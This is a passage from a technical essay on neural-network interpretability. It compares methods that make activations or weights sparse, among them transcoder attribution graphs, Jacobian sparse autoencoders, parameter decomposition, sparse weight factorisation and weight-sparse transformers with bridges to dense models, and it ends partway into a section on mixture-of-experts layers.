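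The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active per token. A 20-token prompt would then have about 4,700 active features and fewer than 11 million possible connections, compared with about 450 trillion pairs in the full set. Eleven million connections are still far too many to read, so Ameisen and colleagues keep only the features and connections that most influence the output. This cuts the number of features about tenfold and connections about 500-fold, but the resulting graph often still has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) introduced software that draws these graphs for openly available models.

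The graphs still include interference between features that are active together. For the input (1, 1, 0) in the three-feature example, the graph would rightly contain the −1/2 connections between features 1 and 2, because they make the output too low.

However, the explanation holds for only one prompt. In the example with A, B and C, another prompt could activate B and make it the most important input. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. A graph for one of these prompts would therefore leave out some of the features that produce "during" on the others.

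The graph omits parts of the computation even for the chosen prompt. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops at "Aunt", the graph links the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally". It doesn't show why the model attended to that word, because the method holds attention patterns fixed. The graph also omits inactive features, which can matter. For example, Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and recognising a familiar name suppresses them, but a graph of the answer would not show the suppression.

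Ameisen and colleagues tested whether the transcoder computes its outputs by the same route as the model by changing activations in the 18-layer model and in its replacement. One layer later, the changes in the two had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew over further layers. The graphs are therefore better evidence about nearby steps than about long chains of them.

### Averaging over many prompts

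Researchers can go beyond a single prompt by choosing a narrow task. Ameisen and colleagues looked at the virtual weights between features that were active on at least 10 of 10,000 addition problems. Most of these weights made sense. For example, features for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 were connected to features for sums that end in 5. Restricting the task removes most unrelated features and therefore most of the interference.

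For text in general, they multiplied each virtual weight by a measure of how often and how strongly its two features fire together. One version is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\, V_{ts}.$$

If two features are never active together, the adjusted weight between them is zero, however large the virtual weight. A significant share of even the largest positive weights in the 18-layer model joined features that were never active together in a sample of about 150 million tokens. For a feature that promotes the names of games, the adjusted list of connections was much easier to interpret than the original.

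However, the adjustment can also make a tiny virtual weight look important if its features often fire together, and it handles inhibition badly. If one feature always switches another off, the two never fire together, so the adjusted weight is zero even though the connection has an effect.

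## Methods that make the connections between features sparse

The adjustments in the previous section start from a dictionary of features and then sort the connections between them. If the dictionary doesn't match the units in which the network computes, sorting won't make the connections simple. Weight-sparse training avoids this problem but requires a new model. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao accepts this downside to get clean circuits. Other methods look for sparse structure inside existing dense models.

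### The case against studying activations alone

A network's activations are a transformed version of its input data, so they contain patterns from the data that the network may never use. Suppose a network receives pairs of numbers that always lie on a complicated curve, but processes each number separately. An autoencoder trained on the activations can give each segment of the curve its own latent, even though nothing in the network depends on the curve.

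The dictionary can also be wrong when the network uses all the information. Suppose a layer represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and later layers use colour and shape separately. A dictionary with latents for blue, red, square and circle needs two active latents for each object. A dictionary with one latent for each kind of object needs only one, so training for sparse activations favours it. However, each of the later units for "blue", "red", "square" and "circle" must then take input from two latents. This requires eight connections in total, compared with four for the first dictionary.

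Computation also leaves by-products, which are directions in the activations that later layers don't use. For example, ten neurons might together approximate $x^2$, with later layers using only the one direction in which their outputs add up to it. The activations alone don't distinguish this direction from the nine perpendicular ones. If the neurons compute only this function, their outgoing weights show which direction is used. Finding the right directions is much harder if 40,000 neurons compute 80,000 such functions in overlapping groups of ten. Many by-products would even look interpretable, because they vary with inputs that matter to the same function.

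These examples count most against autoencoders trained on one layer at a time. They count less against transcoders, because transcoders have to predict a layer's output. One could go further and penalise connections between features in different layers, or split up the weights directly.

One reply is that weights have no meaning until we know what the inputs are. A classifier that separates A from B can have the same weights whatever A and B stand for, so a person could understand every weight and still not know whether the classifier is safe to use. Training leaves some traces of the data in the weights, but only those that helped with the task. It is also hard to tell from weights or activations that a network lacks a concept it should have.

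Naming a unit requires looking at inputs, as the reply says, but data alone are not enough, because the colour and shape example goes wrong even with perfect knowledge of the inputs. Researchers can use the computation to choose the units and the data to name them.

### Jacobian sparse autoencoders

Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, train two TopK autoencoders together, one on the input of an MLP layer and one on its output. They then ask how strongly each output latent depends on each input latent. If $s_x$ and $s_y$ are the two lists of latents, the answer is the Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives:

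$$J_{ij} = \frac{\partial s_{y,i}}{\partial s_{x,j}}.$$

An entry of 0.3 means that a small increase in input latent $j$ raises output latent $i$ by 0.3 times as much.

With 32,000 latents on each side, the Jacobian has about a billion entries for every token, but almost all of them are zero. An output latent outside the top $k$ stays at zero when the inputs change slightly, so its row is zero. Farnik and colleagues also apply TopK to the input latents before decoding them, so an inactive input latent has no effect and its column is zero. At most $k^2$ entries, those between the $k$ active inputs and $k$ active outputs, can be nonzero, which is 1,024 for $k = 32$.

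These zeros follow from sparse activations. The new part is a penalty on the remaining entries:

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \|y - \hat{y}\|^2 + \frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j} |J_{ij}|,$$

where the squared errors are averages over channels. For active latents, the Jacobian has a simple form,

$$J = E\, W_2\, \mathrm{diag}(\phi'(z))\, W_1\, D,$$

where $D$ holds the active decoder columns of the input autoencoder, $E$ holds the active encoder rows of the output autoencoder, and $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the layer's own weights. Each entry is a virtual weight that passes through the layer's neurons. The slopes $\phi'(z)$ of the activation function vary with the input, so the strength of each connection does too. This formula keeps training cheap. On the language model Pythia 70M, a pair took 72 minutes to train, compared with 33 minutes for one ordinary autoencoder.

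The penalty pushes many entries close to zero but not exactly to zero, so Farnik and colleagues count the entries above small thresholds such as 0.01. On Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters, they found far fewer entries above these thresholds than with ordinary autoencoders. Because an L1 penalty could lower the count just by shrinking every entry, they also compared norms that give different weight to large and small entries. They found that the entries did shrink slightly, but most of the change was a real gain in sparsity.

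Reconstruction accuracy depends on $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.5$ on Pythia 410M, replacing activations with their reconstructions preserved the model's predictions only slightly less well than it did with ordinary autoencoders. On Pythia 160M, reconstruction got worse once $\lambda$ exceeded 1, almost entirely in the output autoencoder. Automated explanation scores were about the same as for latents from ordinary autoencoders.

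Farnik and colleagues also applied the method to transformers with random weights. With either type of autoencoder, the Jacobians were sparser in trained models than in random ones, and the penalty increased sparsity much more in the trained models. Earlier work had found that ordinary autoencoders get similar explanation scores on trained and random networks. Jacobian sparsity does distinguish the two, so it is better evidence of learned structure than those scores are.

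A derivative only describes small changes, so an input latent with a near-zero Jacobian entry could still have a large effect if it changed a lot. To test this, Farnik and colleagues subtracted 1 from active input latents in Pythia 410M, where the median activation is 2.5. For 97.7% of pairs, the Jacobian entry almost exactly predicted the size of the change in the output latent. But they changed only one latent at a time. The product $s_1 s_2$, for example, is linear in each factor, but the effect of changing one factor depends entirely on the other. A connection that is weak on one input may therefore be strong on another.

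The strongest connections aren't always informative. One of the largest in Pythia 410M joins two latents that both fire just before the "'t" in words such as "didn't" and "couldn't". This may show only that the layer passes on a feature it received. Farnik and colleagues think interpreting such pairs properly is difficult and leave it to future work.

The penalty also doesn't solve the colour and shape example. Suppose the layer copies colour and shape to separate output latents. On a blue square, separate input latents for "blue" and "square" give two Jacobian entries of 1. A single "blue square" latent also gives two entries, but each is 0.71 because its decoder column has length 1, so the combined latent has the lower penalty. Across all inputs, separate latents have four connections instead of eight, but the penalty doesn't reflect this because it is computed on one input at a time.

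### Splitting the weights into components

Parameter decomposition splits up a network's weights instead of its activations. Braun and colleagues treat all the weights as one long vector and write it as a sum of components, only a few of which should be needed on any input. One component might store the fact that the sky is blue, even if storing it involves many neurons in several layers. Removing that component shouldn't change the output on inputs unrelated to the sky.

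The three features at 120 degrees make a small example. The matrix that compresses them into two channels is

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 & -0.5 \\ 0 & 0.87 & -0.87 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If each column is a component, only the second column matters on the input (0, 1, 0), because the others are multiplied by zero. The rows of the matrix that recovers the features are the same three directions as the columns. On this input, its first and third rows both give −1/2, which ReLU turns into zero, so shrinking or deleting them does not change the output. Explaining this input therefore requires only the components for feature 2, not the interference weights.

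The network's use of its weights is sparse, although the weights and activations themselves are not. Five of the six weights in $W$ are nonzero, and both channels are active on this input. The components are fixed, as weights are, but which components are needed changes with each input, as does which units are active.

Braun and colleagues' original method was expensive because each component had as many numbers as the whole network. It also used gradients to estimate which components mattered, and someone had to choose in advance how many to keep. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed these problems by splitting each weight matrix into smaller pieces, called subcomponents:

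$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top.$$

Subcomponent $c$ takes the dot product of the layer's input with $v_c$ and outputs $u_c$ scaled by the result. A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

A small added network predicts an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent on each input. Training multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between $g_c$ and 1, and penalises any resulting change in the model's output. A second penalty pushes the importances towards zero. A subcomponent should therefore get an importance of zero only if removing any amount of it leaves the output unchanged, however much of the other unimportant subcomponents is also removed.

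This guards against effects that cancel, as in the earlier example with five neurons. If two subcomponents contribute +3 and −3 to an output, deleting both leaves the output unchanged, but multiplying each by its own random number between 0 and 1 gives an average squared error of 1.5. Keeping one and deleting the other gives a squared error of 9. Training can avoid these errors only by treating both subcomponents as important.

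Stochastic Parameter Decomposition recovered the known mechanisms of several toy models, including some that the earlier method could hardly handle. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) then applied a modified version to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The modifications included an adversary that searches for the most damaging multipliers and a penalty on subcomponents that are important too often. The method split 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 remained in use. On average, 205 of these, or 2.1%, had an importance above zero at each token position.

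Each subcomponent on this short list is dense. A subcomponent of an MLP matrix is the product of a vector with 768 entries and another with 3,072, and it normally affects all 2.4 million entries of the matrix.

Using only the short list of subcomponents also makes the model perform worse. The original model has a loss of 2.71, and using all the subcomponents gives 2.72. Randomly weakening the unimportant ones raises the loss to 2.84, and deleting all those with an importance of zero raises it to 2.94, which the original model reached after about 12% of its training.

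The adversary does more damage the longer it searches. The KL divergence (a measure of how much the new predictions differ from the original ones) is 0.83 after 20 steps and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues accept that the decomposition is not robust to such a long search, but argue that complete robustness might not be desirable. This is reasonable, since an unlimited adversary can exploit noise, but it does not establish how much robustness is enough.

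They also compared the method with transcoders by replacing all four MLP layers at once. Their subcomponents gave a lower loss for a given number of active units or parameters. However, they had trained the subcomponents to preserve the model's output and the transcoders to reproduce each layer's activations. When both methods were trained on the same objective, the subcomponents no longer had a clear advantage, though they performed better when the test differed from the training objective.

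Parameter decomposition discourages feature splitting. Suppose a network has one set of weights for all base64 text. Three transcoder latents, each for a different kind of base64 text, can each contain a copy of these weights, but three parameter components can't because they have to add up to the original weights. If each component held a third, every base64 input would need all three, which would raise the penalty on importance. Bushnaq and colleagues found less splitting than in transcoders, with similar interpretability. However, some subcomponents seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, one when the dot product with $v_c$ was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative.

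### Factors with few nonzero entries

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, also split a matrix into simple pieces, but they make the pieces themselves sparse. They approximate $W$ by a product $AB$ and minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|hW - hAB\|^2 \quad \text{with} \quad \|A\|_0 + \|B\|_0 \le K,$$

where $h$ is a row of activations entering the layer and $K$ is the total number of nonzero entries allowed. Each column of $A$ and the matching row of $B$ form a unit that reads from some inputs and writes to some outputs. The zeros in $A$ and $B$ are exact and hold for every input. The units themselves can all be active at once.

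Averaging over real activations focuses the approximation on directions that occur in practice. Yan and colleagues also tried minimising $\|W - AB\|^2$ without any data. At 75% sparsity, this matched the original weights more closely than the version with data (a relative error of 0.366 rather than 0.415), but it raised the model's loss more. This supports the earlier reply that even a method based on weights requires knowledge of the inputs.

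Most of their experiments replace only one matrix, so a circuit here is the part of that matrix needed for a task. In GPT-2 small, they replaced the matrix $W$, which maps the outputs of 3,072 neurons to the 768 channels of the residual stream, with the product of $A$ and $B$. At 50% sparsity, $A$ and $B$ together have half as many nonzero entries as $W$, and the replacement raises the loss by 0.0009. Fitting $A$ and $B$ took 16,384 tokens, while transcoders needed about 2 million for similar accuracy.

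They compared circuits on four tasks by keeping the highest-scoring units and replacing the activations of the rest with their averages. At similar accuracy, their circuits needed fewer edges than those from transcoders or from a modified parameter decomposition. They modified parameter decomposition because the original version didn't preserve the model's predictions well enough for a fair comparison.

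One task requires the model to complete a range of years with a later year. When the test set deleted units to zero, a circuit at 75% sparsity needed 12,303 edges to match the full replacement's score, compared with 184,320 for a transcoder. The transcoder's total corresponds to 48 latents with 3,840 edges each. The sparse circuit used fewer and smaller units, equivalent to about 16 of average size, each with a fifth as many edges as a latent. But the 75% sparse version raised the model's loss by 0.0083, compared with 0.0005 for the transcoder.

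Yan and colleagues also tested exact factorisations with dense factors. These needed more edges than the sparse ones, which shows that splitting a matrix into units doesn't make circuits small by itself. On some tasks, however, the dense factorisations needed about as few units, so part of the sparse method's advantage comes directly from counting fewer edges per unit. When the researchers replaced both matrices of an MLP layer, the results against transcoders were mixed.

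Even the sparse units have many connections. At 50% sparsity, an average unit in the GPT-2 matrix reads from 1,344 neurons and writes to 192 channels, while neurons in a weight-sparse transformer have a few dozen connections. The zeros on the writing side also depend on the basis chosen for the residual stream, and GPT-2's training did not specifically favor zeros there.

Units in different layers are not sparsely connected either. If one unit writes to 192 of the 768 channels and a later unit reads from 192, they share about 48 channels by chance, so the virtual weight between them will almost never be zero. Sparse Weight Decomposition therefore gives sparse connections between its units and the model's own coordinates, but not between the units themselves.

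It is also unclear how interpretable the units are. Yan and colleagues had a language model label six high-scoring units for the year task, and four of the labels involved numbers, quantities or measurements. This fits the task, but the labels came from only 2,048 tokens of Wikipedia text, and many of the published excerpts are about lobsters. The sample is too narrow to establish what a unit does in general. Another set of factors might fit equally well, since the result can depend on the data, the starting point and the sparsity level.

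Replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small is harder because the errors accumulate. With about 68% fewer nonzero weights, the loss was 3.90. Fine-tuning the nonzero entries lowered it to 3.44, close to the 3.45 of a model that Yan and colleagues trained with sparse weights from the start. Their method used 20.6 million tokens and training the sparse model used 2.9 billion, but the first figure excludes the tokens used to train GPT-2. The sparse model was also far denser than the sparsest transformers of Gao and colleagues, with about 1 in 3 weights nonzero instead of 1 in 1,000.

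On two tasks, the two models' circuits were about the same size for a given effect. On the other two, deleting the sparse model's circuit barely affected its performance, while deleting the factorised model's circuit affected performance more. Only MLP neurons could be part of the sparse model's circuits, which may have put it at a disadvantage on tasks that rely on attention.

### Where the zeros are

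The methods differ in what they make sparse and in how closely their explanations follow the original model.

| Method | What has the zeros | For one input or all | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian sparse autoencoders | Derivatives between input and output latents (exactly zero for inactive latents, often near zero for active ones) | One | Unchanged, but the latents reconstruct its activations imperfectly |
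| Parameter decomposition | Importances of weight components | One | Unchanged; the components and a small remainder add up to its weights, but the important ones alone only approximate its output |
| Sparse Weight Decomposition | Entries of the factors $A$ and $B$ | All | Replaced by an approximation in the chosen matrices; replacing the whole model also requires fine-tuning to recover accuracy |

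## Networks that are sparse in both ways

A network can have both few active units on each input and few nonzero weights. The two limits affect each other, and their interaction is easiest to see in dictionary learning, where everything is linear.

### Sparse dictionaries

Dictionary learning approximates data $X$ by a product $DR$, where the columns of $D$ are the atoms and each column of $R$ is the code for one input. A method can impose sparsity on $R$, $D$ or both.

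Making the code sparse can conflict with making the dictionary $D$ sparse. Suppose each input describes an object by 20 numbers, with a 1 for one of ten colours, a 1 for one of ten shapes, and zeros elsewhere. A dictionary with an atom for each property has 20 nonzero entries, and each object needs two active atoms. A dictionary with an atom for each kind of object has 200 nonzero entries, and each object needs only one active atom. If only active atoms are penalised, the second dictionary is better. If the penalty is 1 for each active atom and $c$ for each nonzero entry in $D$, the totals are $2 + 20c$ and $1 + 200c$, so the dictionary of properties has the lower total whenever $c$ is above 1/180. Unlike the Jacobian penalty, which is computed for one input at a time, a penalty on the entries of $D$ applies to the whole dictionary.

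Rubinstein, Zibulevsky and Elad (2010), in *Double Sparsity*, learned dictionaries with both kinds of zeros. In image patches, most useful atoms cover many pixels, so few of their entries are zero. They therefore wrote the dictionary as $D = \Phi A$, where $\Phi$ is a fixed set of simple wave patterns and $A$ is sparse, and minimised

$$\|X - \Phi A R\|_F^2$$

with at most $t$ nonzero entries in each column of $R$ and at most $p$ in each column of $A$. Their algorithm alternates between finding codes for the data and updating the atoms, and each atom's update is itself a small sparse coding problem.

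An input is then a sum of $t$ atoms, each made of $p$ waves, so it can contain about $tp$ waves. Standard methods would usually fail to find so many waves directly, but learning the atoms first makes the search much smaller. With $t = 3$, $p = 16$ and 1,000 waves, there are about $2^{274}$ ways to choose 48 waves, but only about $2^{27}$ ways to choose three atoms from a dictionary of 1,000.

Rubinstein and colleagues tested this on CT scans, using blocks of 8 by 8 by 8 points and 1,000 atoms. An unrestricted dictionary of this size has 512,000 entries, while $A$ has 16,000 nonzero entries at $p = 16$. With only 10,000 noisy training blocks, the unrestricted dictionary overfitted. It represented the training blocks with very few atoms but reconstructed new blocks worse than the sparse dictionary did.

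The sparse dictionary also removed noise from whole scans at least as well as the unrestricted one, though any improvement was usually small, and it was 10 to 20 times faster. On single slices, where it had only 6,400 entries, the unrestricted dictionary was slightly better at low and moderate noise. Zeros in the dictionary therefore helped most when an unrestricted dictionary would have had many entries to learn from limited data. The study measured reconstruction and speed and did not test whether people could interpret the atoms.

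### Limiting activations in a weight-sparse transformer

Gao and colleagues trained transformers with both sparse weights and sparse activations on Python code. They limited the number of nonzero weights and applied AbsTopK wherever a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream, and to the neurons, queries, keys and values. AbsTopK normally kept a quarter of the activations at each of these places and set the rest to zero.

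AbsTopK selects activations by magnitude because these nodes can carry information in both positive and negative values, as the neuron for the type of quotation mark does in the string-closing circuit. If only one of four neurons with the values (0.2, −3, 1, 0.1) could stay active, TopK would keep the 1, while AbsTopK would keep the −3.

Gao and colleagues varied the number of nonzero weights, the total number of weights and the limit on activations, one at a time, and measured the loss on ordinary code and the size of the circuits. Making the activations somewhat sparse improved the trade-off between loss and circuit size, even though the weights were already sparse. But making them sparser still eventually worsened it, to the point where other settings gave both a lower loss and smaller circuits.

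One possible reason is that a very tight limit leaves few units active, which favours units with several meanings, as in Bricken and colleagues' one-neuron model.

Gao and colleagues also report that weight sparsity lets them keep more units active without the features becoming polysemantic. This is plausible, since extra meanings usually need extra connections. If they are right, sparse weights help limit each unit to one meaning, as sparse activations do in an autoencoder. However, they cite the same experiment as evidence, and it measured loss and circuit size, not how many meanings each unit had.

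### How sparse weights could make activations sparser

As Gao and colleagues reduced the number of nonzero weights, the kurtosis of the residual stream rose, which indicates that its activations also became sparser. AbsTopK doesn't guarantee a sparse residual stream, because it limits what each layer adds, but different layers can fill different channels.

A simple argument about sums offers one possible explanation, though it is not one that Gao and colleagues make. It uses excess kurtosis, the statisticians' version, which is 0 for a Gaussian. Suppose a channel is a weighted sum of independent inputs $x_i$ that all have the same distribution. Then

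$$\text{excess}\Big(\sum_i w_i x_i\Big) = \text{excess}(x)\cdot \frac{\sum_i w_i^4}{\big(\sum_i w_i^2\big)^2}.$$

The fraction is the measure $\kappa_4$ from the first section, applied to the weights. For $m$ equal weights it equals $1/m$, so the sum has $1/m$ of the excess kurtosis of its inputs.

A unit that is 1 on about 6% of inputs and 0 on the rest has an excess kurtosis of 12. A sum of 3 such units has an excess kurtosis of 4, and a sum of 300 is almost Gaussian, with an excess kurtosis of only 0.04. A channel with few incoming weights therefore stays closer to the on-off pattern of its inputs than a channel with many, which blurs them together.

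Excess kurtosis depends on the relative sizes of the weights, not just their number. With one weight of 1 and 300 weights of 0.1, it is about 0.77, roughly 19 times as high as with 301 equal weights. A dense network could therefore keep its activations sparse if a few weights dominated each sum.

Real inputs are not independent, so the formula is at best a rough guide. It also describes one channel across many inputs. Kurtosis across the channels of a single token can rise just because some channels are hardly used, as in the diagonal layer in the first section, so higher kurtosis alone doesn't show that individual channels have become more selective.

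### Units with more than two values

The name of a feature usually tells a reader when it is active, but not why it is active at a particular strength. Gao and colleagues tested how much the strength matters by allowing each node in a circuit only two values, $\ell$ and $r$:

$$\psi(x) = \begin{cases} \ell & \text{if } x < (\ell + r)/2, \\ r & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

They first pruned every model to the same task loss, then moved gradually from the original activations to the two-valued ones and measured how much the loss rose. If the loss barely rises, a reader can describe each node as a switch.

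Circuits generally tolerated this better when the model had more nonzero weights and the same total number of weights, though the results were noisy. Circuit size followed the opposite trend, with fewer nonzero weights giving smaller circuits. Increasing the total number of weights while keeping the number of nonzero ones fixed made circuits both smaller and more tolerant.

Gao and colleagues don't explain the conflict, but the bracket-counting circuit suggests a reason. One of its nodes has three levels, for text outside a list, inside a flat list and inside a nested list. A node with only two values couldn't distinguish all three. Two on-off channels could hold the same information, but they would need about twice as many weights to write and read. Putting several levels into one channel therefore saves weights when they are scarce.

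A node with three activation levels can still be easy to understand. Some attention keys in these models increase steadily through the text, so later tokens receive more attention, which is also understandable. But if sparser weights lead a network to put more information into each activation, counting edges will exaggerate how much simpler the circuit has become.

### Bridges to dense models

These results are all about models that Gao and colleagues trained to be sparse. To study an ordinary dense model, they trained a weight-sparse model alongside it and connected the two with bridges, one before each attention layer and one before each MLP layer.

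Each bridge has an encoder $f_i$, a linear map followed by AbsTopK, which estimates the sparse model's activations $h_i^s$ from the dense model's residual activations $h_i^d$. A linear decoder $g_i$ maps back. A bridge is in effect a sparse autoencoder whose latents are the sparse model's residual channels. In an ordinary autoencoder, the latents only have to reconstruct the activations, and dense connections may join them to features in other layers. A bridge's latents also have to work as the inputs and outputs of layers with few weights, so a reader can follow a feature from one layer to the next through the sparse model's own connections.

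Training adds three terms to the usual prediction loss. One makes the two sets of activations match:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{NMSE}\big(f_i(h_i^d),\, h_i^s\big) + \mathrm{NMSE}\big(g_i(h_i^s),\, h_i^d\big),$$

where NMSE is the squared error after normalisation. Two models could have matching activations at each step and still respond differently to a change, so the other terms test hybrids of the two. One kind of hybrid runs the dense model up to some layer, crosses the bridge and finishes in the sparse model. The other kind starts in the sparse model and finishes in the dense one. The loss penalises any difference between a hybrid's predictions and those of the dense model.

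A four-layer model has four attention layers and four MLP layers, so with two such models there are $2^8 = 256$ ways to choose which model computes each layer. Training only uses hybrids that switch models once, so the sparse model might fail to match the dense one when a computation switches more than once.

Gao and colleagues tested the bridges by steering a four-layer dense model, that is, changing its activations to alter its output. They picked a channel in the sparse model that seemed to represent something relevant to the task. They ran the sparse model on two prompts that differed in this respect and took the difference between the channel's activations at each token. They used the bridge to convert this difference into a change in the dense model's activations, which they applied at strengths from 0 to 1.

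In one test, the channel recorded whether a string had opened with a single or double quotation mark. The string in the prompt opened with a double mark, and the change was meant to make that mark look like a single one. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply.

The other test used a channel that is strongly negative on lines beginning with "if", "while" or "except", which should end in a colon. The prompt ended in "return True", which should be followed by a new line. Steering the channel towards its value for "while True" made a colon more likely, but the effect was weaker than in the quotation mark test.

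These tests show that a single channel in the sparse model can correspond to a direction that matters in the dense one, but not that the dense model computes its answer with the same circuit. Gao and colleagues call the work preliminary and chose both channels by hand. Subtracting the dense model's activations on one prompt from those on the other would probably also have given a direction that changes the output, so a comparison with that simpler method would be useful.

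Bridges could still save compute if researchers only want to explain part of a dense model. Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged sparse model on a narrow set of tasks, such as those involving deception or refusal.

### Sparse weights with k winners

The transformer experiments don't cover every combination of sparse or dense weights with limited or unlimited activations. In *How Can We Be So Dense?*, Ahmad and Scheinkman (2019) compared all four combinations in one layer of a small image classifier to test whether sparsity makes a network robust to noise.

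In their sparse layers, each unit reads from a random subset of the inputs. Training never changes which connections exist, unlike the method of Gao and colleagues. A k-winners rule, like TopK, then chooses which units stay active. To stop a few units from always winning, the layer multiplies each unit's activation by

$$e^{\beta(\hat a - d)}$$

when choosing the winners. Here $d$ is how often the unit has won recently, and $\hat a$ is how often it should win. With $\beta = 1.5$ and a target of 10%, a unit that has won half the time has its activation multiplied by 0.55, and one that has never won has it multiplied by 1.16. The winners then keep their original activations. The rule thus fixes how many units fire on each input and also pushes each unit towards firing on a similar share of inputs.

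Sparse weights make a unit robust to accidental matches with unrelated inputs only if the inputs are sparse too. Suppose a unit connects to four inputs and responds if at least two of them are active. If 4 of 20 inputs are active at random, the unit responds 16% of the time. If 4 of 200 are active, it responds only 0.18% of the time, but if 100 of 200 are active, it responds 69% of the time.

Ahmad and Scheinkman trained classifiers on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and tested them at 11 noise levels, with up to half of the pixels replaced by a nearly white value. The four networks below share the same kind of k-winner layers for processing the image, and differ in the hidden layer that follows:

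| Weights in the hidden layer | Activity in the hidden layer | Accuracy without noise | Correct answers over all noise levels, of 110,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | ReLU | 98.89% | 102,328 |
| 30% nonzero | ReLU | 98.92% | 70,566 |
| Dense | 14.3% winners | 98.20% | 100,322 |
| 30% nonzero | 14.3% winners | 99.09% | 103,764 |

The network with sparse weights and sparse activity did best, but only slightly better than the one with neither in this layer. The effect of sparse weights depended on whether the activity was also sparse. With k-winners, sparse weights gave slightly more correct answers than dense weights, while with ReLU they greatly reduced robustness, even though accuracy on clean images hardly changed.

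The second row needs some caution. The paper's parameter table gives 30% nonzero weights for this network, but the text gives 0.3%, which would be a much more extreme test. The layers also differed in size, with 1,000 units in the ReLU layers and 700 in the k-winner layers. Ahmad and Scheinkman conclude that sparsity helps at any level, which this row contradicts. A network with no sparse layers scored 97,040.

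On recordings of spoken digits, a network with both kinds of sparsity was again more robust to noise than a dense one. Over all noise levels, it gave 11,233 correct answers, compared with 8,730 for the dense network. In its hidden layer, 40% of the weights were nonzero and 12.5% of the inputs were active, so only 5% of the multiplications involved two nonzero numbers. The software couldn't take advantage of the zeros, so the network ran no faster.

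The same multiplication reduces the number of connections a reader has to examine. If a neuron has 40 incoming weights and a quarter of its inputs are active, about 10 connections matter for a given example. However, Ahmad and Scheinkman didn't examine what their units respond to, and random connections give little reason to expect each unit to have a clear meaning. According to *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025), much of the earlier research on k-winners aimed at efficiency. That paper instead uses the k-winners rule to make transformers more interpretable, with extra gating weights that choose the winners.

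### Penalties on activity and weights

A network may also learn units that each have one meaning, even without a limit on the number of nonzero values. In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) penalise the sum of squared activations and the sum of squared weights, and require activations to be nonnegative. They chose these constraints because neurons in the brain can't fire at negative rates, and both firing and connections use energy. Squared penalties shrink large values but don't usually produce zeros. The constraints can still make each neuron respond to a single factor, which is one of the independent properties that vary in the data.

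Suppose two factors $e_1$ and $e_2$ are independent and uniform between −1 and 1. Two neurons can represent them separately, as $e_1 + 1$ and $e_2 + 1$, where the added 1 keeps the activations from going below zero. The average sum of squared activations is then 2.67. They can also mix the factors, as

$$0.8e_1 - 0.6e_2 + 1.4 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.6e_1 + 0.8e_2 + 1.4.$$

The mixed neurons carry the same information, but each can fall to −1.4 without the offset, so they need a larger offset. Their average sum of squares is 4.59. Keeping the factors in separate neurons gives a lower average because each neuron needs only enough offset for one factor.

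The penalty on weights closes the same rescaling loophole that L1 autoencoders have.

Whittington and colleagues proved that the lowest-energy code has one factor per neuron when activations are a linear function of the factors and the next layer can reconstruct the data exactly from those activations. The proof also fixes the size of the output weights and assumes that the factors contribute to the data with equal strength in perpendicular directions. The published version omitted the linearity condition, which a later correction added along with a counterexample. In the counterexample, four ReLU neurons hold the positive and negative parts of $(e_1 + e_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(e_1 - e_2)/\sqrt{2}$. They need no offset, so they use half the energy of the best linear code, although every neuron depends on both factors. Splitting $e_1$ and $e_2$ in the same way would use the same amount of energy,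 so in this case the energy penalty does not favor separating the factors.

The evidence for nonlinear networks is experimental. Whittington and colleagues measured how much information each neuron carries about each known factor, then calculated the main factor's share of that neuron's total. They averaged this share over neurons and rescaled it so that 0 means each neuron is equally informative about all factors and 1 means each neuron is informative about only one. With six factors and an average share of 75%, the score is 0.7. In networks with one hidden layer, the score was high only when all the constraints were present. In deeper networks with nonlinear data, the early layers mixed the factors and the later ones separated them. The study did not count nonzero weights or look for circuits, and it used artificial data whose factors were known in advance. *How much neuroscience does a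 neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) uses the same argument to explain why the brain has specialised cells, such as grid cells, which track an animal's location.

Whittington and colleagues also tried sparsity penalties, but with six independent factors, neither sparse activations nor sparse weights separated the factors. The example with two factors shows why sparse activations failed. Ignoring the offsets, the average sum of absolute activations is 1 if each neuron has its own factor, but 0.94 if the neurons hold $(e_1 + e_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(e_1 - e_2)/\sqrt{2}$, so an L1 penalty favours mixing.

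The result reverses for categories, because only one is present at a time. A category with its own neuron has a sum of 1, while one spread equally over two neurons has a sum of 1.41. In the experiments, an L1 penalty on activations separated six categories. Such a penalty suits properties that are usually absent, such as a particular word or language, but it can favour units that mix properties that always have some value, such as position or brightness.

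## Errors that come from treating the two as one

Because people use "sparse" for both weights and activations, they often mistake evidence about one for evidence about the other. Each of the six errors below comes from this mistake or from confusing zeros in a network with zeros in someone's analysis of it.

### "Sparse" mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts layer contains $N$ separate sub-networks, called experts, and a router that picks $N_A$ of them for each token. Its output is

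$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i E_i(x),$$

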